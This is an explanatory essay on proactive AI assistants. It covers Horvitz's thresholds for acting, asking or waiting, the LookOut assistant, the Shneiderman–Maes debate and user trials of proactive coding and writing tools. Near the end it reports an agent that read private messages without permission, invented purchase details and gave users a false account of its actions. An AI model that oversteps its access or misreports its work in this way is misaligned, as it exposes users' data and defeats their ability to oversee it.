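Horvitz adds the middle option of asking the user whether she wants help. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than a wanted one, since she has to stop and answer. Suppose she is deep in other work, so that acting gains 0.6 compared with doing nothing if she wants the help and loses 0.9 if she doesn't. Suppose also that asking gains 0.5 and loses 0.1 in the same two cases.

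- Asking beats doing nothing when *p* is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17%.
- Acting beats asking by 0.1 when she wants the help and does worse by 0.8 when she doesn't, so the assistant should act without asking only above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 89%.

Between 17% and 89% it should ask. Without that option, it would have acted on anything above 60%.

Horvitz built these choices into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or schedule something. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or acted on its own. When it acted, it worked out the date from phrases such as "tomorrow", opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't identify a day, it showed the most likely week. In one mode, an animated character asked the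 question aloud and, if the user ignored it, made an apologetic gesture and vanished.

Users could also call LookOut by clicking an icon that stayed on the screen, and they could set it to act only when called. Horvitz considers it necessary to let users call a system directly because a system that guesses will sometimes miss a real need. Users could also change the utilities or the thresholds.

LookOut kept learning from what people did as they worked. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as an example of one that called for scheduling, so it could learn what a person wanted even if she had never clicked its icon. A chatbot in a separate window doesn't get this evidence. When the manager adds up her columns by hand, the chatbot receives no sign that she would have liked the totals.

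Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer messages before accepting help, up to a point, so he made LookOut wait longer before offering help with those messages. The paper describes the design but doesn't compare how well people worked with and without it.

### When a user should call

The user's decision is the mirror image of the assistant's. Let *q* be the chance, as she believes it to be, that the assistant will succeed. If *V* is the benefit of a right answer and *C* is the cost of asking and checking, she should call when

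*q* × *V* > *C*

Totalling the claims by hand takes the manager 40 minutes, while asking and checking take 10. She should call if she thinks the chance of success is above 10/40, or 25%. (This assumes that her check catches any wrong answer. If she skips the check, asking costs less, but she has to allow for the damage that a wrong total would do.)

Errors in *q* have very different consequences depending on their direction. Suppose she overrates the assistant's ability to find duplicates in a batch of claims with messy names. It succeeds 10% of the time, but she puts the figure at 75%, as if she had already seen three successes in four tries. She calls it, finds a mistake and lowers her estimate. After nine failures in a row, her estimate is 3 in 13, or 23%. If the same 25% threshold applies, she stops calling it.

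With the column totals she makes the opposite mistake. The assistant gets them right 95% of the time, but she puts the figure at 20%, as if she had seen one success in five tries. That is below her 25% threshold, so she does the sums herself and loses an average of 0.95 × 40 − 10 = 28 minutes each time. A single success would raise her estimate to 2 in 6, or 33%, and she would start calling the assistant, but she won't see one because her low estimate keeps her from trying.

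People who overrate an assistant don't always correct their view either. The students who never learned the right answers kept following an advisor that had been wrong every time. But someone who uses an assistant too much produces failures that she or a colleague might notice, whereas someone who never calls it gets no evidence of how well it works.

Bad luck can lead a new user to believe that an assistant can't do a task it usually handles. If the assistant succeeds 80% of the time, one new user in 25 will see it fail on the first two attempts (0.2² = 0.04). Anyone who gives up then will keep that belief, though the next few attempts would probably have changed it.

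### Abilities that nobody calls on

People who used the first voice assistants often gave up early. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people who had used Siri, Google Now or Cortana regularly for at least a month. In most cases, people formed lasting expectations of an assistant after it failed between two and six times at an important task. One man stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several failed attempts. After an assistant failed at complex tasks, people often fell back on using it for very basic ones, such as setting reminders.

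Half the participants said they didn't know what their assistant could do. Some felt lost among the possibilities, while others assumed there were few. One complained that the assistant had "a captive audience" and could simply have told him.

Participants who overrated an assistant could also end up underrating it. Those with less technical knowledge tended to expect more. When tasks failed, they were more likely to decide that the assistant couldn't learn, and they experimented less. Participants who understood the difficulty of speech recognition expected less and kept trying.

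The two most committed users deliberately tested their assistants. One told Siri who his parents were, then asked it to remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. The other hoped to use Siri with clients who had physical and mental health problems. Under the invocation rule, a large benefit *V* made the assistant worth calling even when success was doubtful, so these two gathered evidence that the other users never saw.

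Many of the people who gave up may have been right to do so at the time. Four of the five women found that their assistant couldn't reliably recognise their voices, and further attempts would probably have failed too. Giving up becomes a mistake if the system later improves and the user doesn't go back. Luger and Sellen's sample was small, mostly British and mostly male. It also left out everyone who had abandoned voice assistants altogether, so the interviews probably understate how often people gave up.

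Today's assistants can do far more, but users still have to know about an ability before they can use it. Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that Donald Norman co-founded, ran usability tests of AI features on major platforms in 2025. According to Furze's *IYKYK*, most participants didn't expect such features, didn't notice them, and couldn't find them even when directed to look. *Make AI Features Discoverable* (2025), an article by the design agency Eleken, gives a similar account and describes the tests as qualitative. Qualitative tests usually follow a small number of people closely, so they are good at revealing a problem but can't measure what share of users have it.

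Designers distinguish findability, whether people can locate a feature they know exists, from discoverability, whether they come across one they didn't know about. Chatbots have poor discoverability. Furze points out that Microsoft Word shows a ribbon of buttons, while a chatbot shows little more than an empty text box.

Furze, who trains teachers to use AI and has worked with more than 300 schools, also finds that a person's first use of an assistant tends to limit what they try later. A teacher who first asked ChatGPT to summarise a document sees it as a summarising tool and doesn't think of asking it to analyse data. Furze sells training and so has an interest in this diagnosis, but it fits the chat logs in which people settled into fixed habits of phrasing within a few sessions.

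People may do well with an assistant once somebody else has thought of the task. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers gave 31 people deliberately simple tasks to carry out with Operator and Manus, two commercial AI agents. Participants generally completed the tasks, but they struggled because the agents' capabilities didn't match their mental models, and because the agents operated as if users already trusted them, without first giving them reason to. At home, participants would also have had to think of tasks that the agents could do.

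Low use doesn't prove that people underrate AI, however. Smashing Magazine's opinion piece *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life* (2026) argues that many AI features get little use because they are added as an afterthought and interrupt the way people normally work. In the invocation rule, such features have a small *V* or a large *C*, so even a user with an accurate *q* would not call the assistant. Making them more visible would only add clutter. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to ask non-users what they think a feature can do, then see whether they keep using it after a successful demonstration.

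### What unasked help gives and takes away

One unrequested offer of help could be enough to change the mind of the manager who underrates the assistant's arithmetic. If the assistant puts correct totals under her columns, she sees it succeed at a task that her own rule had kept her from giving it.

Horvitz's formula leaves out this benefit, because it counts only what the help is worth on the present occasion. Let *K* be the value of learning that the assistant has an ability. If she learns this whether or not she wants the help today, acting gains *B* + *K* when she wants it and loses *L* − *K* when she doesn't. The threshold becomes

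(*L* − *K*) / (*L* + *B*)

With *L* at 0.9, *B* at 0.6 and *K* at 0.3, the threshold falls from 60% to 40%. But she can learn of an ability only once. When she has seen the totals and knows she can ask for them, *K* is close to zero and the threshold returns to 60%. An assistant should therefore offer a service less freely once the user knows about it, unless an update has changed what it can do.

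*L* covers the harm of interruption from a single offer. Ten unwanted offers in a day may do more than ten times the harm of one if they lead the manager to switch the assistant off and lose the help she would have wanted.

The manager may also accept work she didn't ask for without checking it. When she has to call the assistant, she first considers whether the job suits it, which keeps some bad jobs away from it. In the earlier example, the assistant botches 20 of her 100 jobs. If she knows which 20, she can earn as much from a proactive assistant as from one she calls, because she can discard those jobs after it does them. But if she accepts everything, the botched jobs wipe out her earnings. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are less careful with work they didn't request, and the next section describes trials of proactive assistants.

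A third objection is that the user loses the choice of when to rely on AI. In *How AI features are pushed*, Hidde describes research by Nolwenn Maudet, Anaëlle Beignon and Thomas Thibault on how technology companies present AI features. They found that most of these features sit at the centre of the screen, are always on and are hard to disable. Companies can also change an interface for every user overnight.

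The findings that companies display AI features prominently and that people overlook them may concern different products, but both can be true of the same one. People can see from a button with a sparkle on it that a program contains AI, but not what the AI could do for the document in front of them.

The company that sells an assistant usually chooses its threshold, and may want people to use it more than they would like to. If the manager loses 0.9 from an unwanted intervention but the company counts the loss as 0.3, the assistant will act whenever *p* is above one third, although it should act only when *p* is above 0.6. At *p* = 0.4, she then loses an average of 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30 per intervention. LookOut's adjustable utilities let users correct such errors if they found the setting.

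### Control and delegation

Before Horvitz published his formula, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* whether people should operate software themselves or delegate tasks to programs that act for them.

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted software to be predictable and users to be in control, so that they would take responsibility for what they did. He favoured "direct manipulation", in which people see objects on the screen, change them in small reversible steps and get immediate feedback. His FilmFinder showed some 1,500 films as coloured dots, which people narrowed down with sliders. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, unexpected lines of dots represented groups of people arrested in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern a person would spot.

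Pattie Maes of MIT replied that computers were becoming too complex, and their users too inexperienced, for people to do everything themselves. She said that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car, she would rather leave the job to a mechanic. Her laboratory built agents that learned a person's interests and acted without being asked. One looked ahead through the links on a web page for subjects the user liked, and another recommended films the user hadn't thought to ask about.

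A mishap with Shneiderman's autofocus camera during the debate illustrated his point about mental models. A colleague took photographs with it, and most came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the picture, but the colleague didn't know this and had pointed it at the stage in general. The autofocus worked as its makers intended, but he needed to know how the camera chose what to focus on to get a sharp picture.

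Maes's and Shneiderman's views were closer than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users must be able to understand and bypass them. She also chose tasks in which mistakes did little harm (a small *L* in Horvitz's terms), such as recommending web pages. Shneiderman accepted adaptive programs as long as they worked beneath the interface and left it predictable. Neither presented a trial that compared the approaches, and Shneiderman ended by calling for more studies of real users doing real tasks.

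A modern chatbot fits neither of their visions. The user takes the initiative, as Shneiderman wanted, but she lacks the visible objects and controls that would show her what she can do.

### Designs between the two

Before an assistant helps, either the user or the assistant has to notice that it could be useful, and one of them has to decide to go ahead. A design can have one notice and the other decide.

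| Design | Who notices the opportunity | Who decides to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Empty chat box | The user | The user |
| Button that appears when the user selects text | The user and the assistant | The user |
| Sign that the assistant could help | The assistant | The user |
| Question from the assistant | The assistant | The user |
| Unasked action that the user can edit or discard | The assistant | The assistant |

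The workplace program Notion offers its tool for summarising text as a button in a small toolbar that appears when someone highlights a passage, according to Fortune's *It isn’t our goal for design to be distinctive* (2026). Randy Hunt, Notion's head of design, told Fortune that a program can't have every new tool "screaming at you". Users discover the tool when they might want it, and can easily ignore it.

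Users who had set LookOut to wait until called could still have a red tick appear on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and could point at the icon to see what it proposed to do. Maes suggested something similar for FilmFinder, with an agent highlighting the parts of the display that were likely to interest the user. Users can learn about an ability from such signs without the assistant doing the work for them, so they have no finished result to accept unchecked. But because the signs are easy to ignore, they are also easy to miss when users would want the help, as the people in Nielsen Norman Group's tests missed the features on their screens.

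When an assistant acts unasked, its developers can limit the damage from a wrong guess. For example, LookOut showed a week when it couldn't identify the day, and OpenAI gives Dots read-only access. The manager can glance at an unasked list of possible duplicates and ignore it, but an assistant that deleted the claims could cause her serious problems.

An offer of help is also a convenient place for the assistant to explain its limits. Maes wanted users to understand both what an agent does and what its limits are. If the assistant offers to look for duplicates and adds that it may miss names with two spellings, the manager learns about both the ability and the weakness while she has the claims in front of her.

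## Trials of assistants that offer help unasked

Code editors are a convenient place to study unasked help because the assistant can see the work in progress and a failed test can reveal a mistake within seconds. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 15 professional developers did their normal jobs for five days with a proactive assistant that suggested improvements to code quality, such as safer error handling.

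### Three moments to interrupt a developer

The assistant made 229 offers, each in a small notice that the developer could open, close or ignore. Three events could trigger an offer:

- The developer asked the AI to edit some code, and a language model judged the request too vague, perhaps because it asked for a fix without describing the error. Developers opened 46% of these 35 offers and closed 23%.
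- The developer rejected an edit that the AI had proposed. Developers opened 31% of these 39 offers and closed 62%. One said they felt "like advertisement".
- The developer made a commit, which means saving a finished set of changes to the project's history. Developers opened 52% of these 155 offers.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that people welcome suggestions more between tasks than during them. A developer who has just made a commit still cares about those changes but no longer has to keep the next step in mind. The gap between 52% and 31% is probably not due to chance, although the same few developers received many of the offers, but the gap between 52% and 46% could easily be. Under Horvitz's rule for when to act, offers that people want 31% of the time are worth making only if the harm from an unwanted offer is less than 0.45 times the benefit of a wanted one (0.31/0.69 = 0.45).

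Based on the percentages, developers opened about 109 offers, but the study's timing data include only 33 cases in which they then accepted or copied the code. Some of the other suggestions may still have been useful as advice.

Offers of help after a vague request or a rejected edit went only to developers who had just called the AI themselves, so only the offers after commits could reach someone who hadn't thought of using it. One developer learned from the assistant that loading a file might cause an error, a risk they had missed while following the official instructions.

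### What the faster responses mean

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code the assistant offered unasked, compared with 101 seconds for code they had requested. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the unrequested code was easier to understand because it fitted the developers' current task.

The kind of code also differed. Most unasked suggestions were patches, which the editor could apply directly and show as marked changes. Examples that the developer had to adapt made up 42% of the requested code but only 15% of the unasked code. Suppose that a patch takes *P* seconds and an example takes *E* seconds, whoever started the exchange. For this difference alone to explain the gap,

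0.85*P* + 0.15*E* = 45

0.58*P* + 0.42*E* = 101

which gives about 14 seconds for a patch and 221 for an example. An example would have to take 16 times as long as a patch, so the kind of code probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. Developers may also have asked for help with harder problems than the assistant raised by itself.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Timing ended only when a developer accepted or copied the code, so the averages exclude any code that developers read and rejected. The statistical test compares matched pairs, but the 33 unrequested cases had no natural matches among the 50 requested ones, so the researchers picked 33 of the 50 at random.

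Even if developers deal with unasked help more quickly, a short response time can mean that they understood the code quickly or barely checked it. The researchers collected no code, to protect privacy, so they could not tell how many accepted suggestions were wrong.

### A short trial of a vendor's own product

JetBrains, which makes the editor, supported the research, employed two of its four authors and recruited the developers from its own panel. All the developers already used the editor and used AI tools at least weekly. People with less experience or less goodwill towards the company might have opened fewer offers.

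The number of machines sending data fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Developers opened offers at a steady rate, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that interest outlasted the novelty. But people who disliked the offers may have been more likely to leave, in which case a steady rate could mean that those who remained were losing interest. For example, if half the developers open 70% of offers and half open 30%, the average is 50%. If the less interested half leaves, the average should rise to 70%, so it would stay at 50% only if the others began opening fewer offers.

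Two thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. We can't tell whether their caution was well calibrated or excessive without knowing how many suggestions were right.

It also did not test what developers learned about the assistant, although two comments suggest that they learned something. One developer said that it was good at finding and removing repeated code. Another found that it flagged repetition that the program needed. Together, the comments describe part of an error boundary. The assistant could find repetition but couldn't always distinguish deliberate repetition from the rest. A developer who knew only that it was good at finding repetition might accept a harmful change.

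### More tests passed, more interruptions

In a controlled trial reported in *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, which offered help unasked. The standard proactive version offered up to three suggestions when the student paused or the program failed, but waited at least 20 seconds between offers made during pauses. Students passed 18% more tests with it than with the ordinary chatbot, and 90% preferred it.

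A second version also let students preview each change in their code. It raised the number of tests passed by 12%, and 80% of students preferred it to the chatbot. A third version waited only five seconds between offers and made up to five suggestions at a time. It raised the number of tests passed by the same amount, but only 47% of students preferred it to the chatbot, and many called it distracting or annoying. The differences in test results between the three versions could be due to chance.

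The comparison with the chatbot favours the proactive versions because they could see the student's code and the chatbot couldn't. One student called the chatbot "pretty useless" for this reason. An assistant that saw the code but waited to be asked might have produced much of the gain. Still, some students said they hadn't known what to ask the chatbot, and others received suggestions they wouldn't have thought to ask for.

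*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a coding agent that shared the same model and basic instructions. The first waited for requests. The second sent messages and edited code unasked. The third did the same but showed its position in the file with a moving cursor and could attach conversations to particular lines. Eighteen students used each version for one task.

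| Average result | Waits for requests | Acts unasked | Acts unasked, with visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Feeling of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students again dealt with unasked help faster, but they did not finish their tasks significantly sooner. They also felt more disrupted and, without the visible cursor, less aware of what the agent was doing. The cursor seemed to reduce both problems, but the difference from the proactive version without it was not statistically significant.

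The agent often misread why people stopped or typed. It treated a long pause as a sign that a student needed help, when the student was often thinking hard. It also treated code comments as requests, though one student wrote them as personal notes. People who use a proactive assistant therefore also have to learn which of their own actions will trigger it.

Several students worried about losing control of their code or no longer understanding it. Half came to rely on the agent to write code while they reviewed it, and one said that its code "looks very convincing". This could make errors harder to catch, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the code depends on tests to find them. But Pu and colleagues did not test the students' understanding, so the evidence that it declined comes from interviews.

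They also write that students "calibrated their mental model" of the agent as they worked. They base this on what the students said and did, and did not compare the students' expectations with how often the agent was right.

### Writing partners that people set up themselves

Users can reduce unwanted interruptions by deciding in advance what help they want. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people at a large software company created their own AI partners and wrote with them for a week. Users gave each partner a role, chose whether it should check whether to offer help after a pause, a finished sentence or a text selection, and described when its help would be useful. One partner, for instance, supplied facts when the writer was trying to support an example.

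When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opened the suggestion, usually a question, and the writer could then ask the partner to change the text. The partners offered 1,100 suggestions in 66 sessions averaging 17 minutes, about one a minute.

Writers ignored 58% of the offers, opened 20% only to read or discuss them, and asked the partner to write something in the other 22%. They ignored offers most often after a pause (64%) and least often after selecting text (35%), which at least shows which part of the text they are thinking about.

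An ignored offer may still have been useful, since some writers wanted help available without having to use it. Satisfaction ratings averaged 8.2 out of 10 and rose by about a third of a point with each session. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to experience. The writers may have learned to set up better partners, learned which offers to ignore, or grown used to the tags. Without a comparison group, the ratings can't show which.

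Setting up a partner also requires a mental model, because the writers had to anticipate where they would struggle and what an AI could do about it. People who can't imagine a useful partner therefore get less help from this design. Of the 54 partners the writers created, 35 were active in only one session. Some were probably made for a single piece of writing, and others may not have been worth keeping.

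Once a partner was running, it could suggest things its creator had not foreseen. One writer said of using a chatbot, "I don't even know what question to ask." The partners asked questions themselves, but this did not always solve the problem. The same writer pointed out that hinting that something is missing does little to help a person who doesn't know what it could be.

Each suggestion began by saying what the partner thought the writer was trying to do, so writers could spot a misunderstanding before reading the advice. It also made one writer confident that the advice would be relevant. That confidence is reasonable as long as the writer doesn't take relevance as evidence that the facts are right.

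Good timing may also raise trust. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people rated an assistant as more efficient, dependable and benevolent when it helped at suitable moments than when it helped at unsuitable or random ones. If the help was equally accurate in each case, something other than accuracy made the assistant seem more dependable.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) studies respect for the user's wishes separately from accuracy. Participants read records of a simulated week with an agent that does every task correctly, but sometimes acts without the approval a person wanted or keeps making suggestions after being told to go ahead. They rate their trust in the agent after days 2, 4 and 7. Because the agent makes no errors in its tasks, the design can show whether trust falls when it ignores the user's wishes, but not whether people learn which tasks an agent gets wrong.

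### Products already in use

Companies now sell proactive assistants for everyday life, but the public evidence about them consists mostly of reviews and reported failures. One reviewer, Ortiz, had rarely found a use for an AI agent before she clicked on the tab for OpenAI's Dots by chance and set it up. Without further instructions, it began to send observations that amazed her. Her experience is an example of unasked help overcoming low expectations, although one review can't show how often this happens.

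In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) argues that unasked prompts solve the "blank page" problem. Many people try a new assistant with one idea, often from a friend, and don't know what to do next. He points out that the startup Instinct messages users from the start about what its assistant can do. He also warns that people will switch off an assistant that interrupts too often or seems to know too much about them.

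Neither Ortiz nor Siegler reports how many offers people accept or how many people switch these assistants off. Siegler notes that Meta's assistant, Muse, was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but many people who download a popular app may soon stop using it. Figures for Dots may also become harder to interpret in January 2027, when OpenAI will turn it on by default for business customers. Some people will then count as users without having chosen it.

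According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), internal company posts describe Muse accessing encrypted personal messages, inventing information about purchases and sending users chats apparently meant for other people. Reuters also reports that employees feared it was mixing up accounts and exposing private data. The posts show that serious problems occurred, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of users and actions.

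Users may not learn of such behaviour by asking the assistant. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Muse also gave a false account of what it was doing. A separate record of the assistant's actions is a better source. OpenAI has added one to Dots, where users can see background work and stop or redirect it.

ChatGPT also takes initiative in a more limited way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes tasks that start when a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of an email, and pause before any action that requires approval. The user still has to think of the task, but people can share tasks, so a user can copy one from a colleague that they would never have thought of themselves.

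| Assistant | What starts the help | What the user sees | How the user can stop or undo it | What the source measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-quality assistant (Kuo and colleagues) | A vague request, a rejected edit or a commit | A small notice, then a suggestion with reasons | Close the notice or reject the change | Offers opened, response times, opinions |
| Coding chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | A pause, a program error or a request | Short summaries that open into details | Delete the suggestion or, in one version, reverse the change | Tests passed, preferences, use of suggestions |
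| Coding agent (Pu and colleagues) | Events such as a pause, a comment or a program run | Messages and direct edits, with a cursor in one version | Dismiss the message or reverse the edit | Task and response times, disruption, awareness |
| Writing partners (Zhang and colleagues) | A pause, sentence end or selection that fits the user's own conditions | A tag that fades, then a question | Ignore the tag or reverse the edit | Offers opened and used, satisfaction |
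| ChatGPT tasks (OpenAI) | An event that the user chose | The result, or a request for approval | Withhold approval where an action requires it | No trial |
| Dots (Ortiz) | The assistant's own background checks | Notifications and a view of background work | Stop or redirect the work | No trial |

Users can easily undo an assistant's changes to a paragraph or a piece of code, but they can't undo the sharing of a private chat with a stranger. Someone who gives an assistant access to her messages therefore needs to know more about it beforehand than someone who lets it suggest a sentence.

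### Whether unasked help makes up for a poor mental model

The trials support part of the claim that proactive help makes up for a poor mental model. People received useful suggestions they hadn't known to request, and they didn't have to think of the assistant first. But most participants already had experience with AI, and none of the trials compared people with accurate and inaccurate beliefs about the assistant.

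Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether unasked help makes up for inexperience with AI tools. If it does, students who rarely used such tools should have gained more from the help than frequent users, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The comparison is weak because only about a third of the 65 students rarely used AI tools, and frequent users don't necessarily have an accurate mental model.

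Judged by test results, the students produced better code without first studying where the assistant failed. This counts against a strict version of the opposing claim, that people need a good mental model before they accept unasked help. The students could use tests to find errors, and they could try again. Professional developers could also reject some bad suggestions because they knew their own code, regardless of what they knew about the assistant.

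Many everyday tasks lack those safeguards. When an assistant invents a detail about a purchase, the user may have nothing to compare it with, so she depends on knowing when to doubt the assistant.

None of the trials planted errors to see whether people check unasked work less carefully, and none asked people to predict which tasks the assistant would get right. A better trial would give everyone the same assistant, with the same view of their work, and plant errors in some of what it produces. The assistant would offer help to half the people and wait for the other half to ask. After a few weeks, the researchers would stop the offers and see which jobs people in each group chose to give the assistant. If offers teach people what it can do, the group that received them should give it more of the jobs it does well. If offers also make people careless, that group should have accepted more of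 the planted errors.
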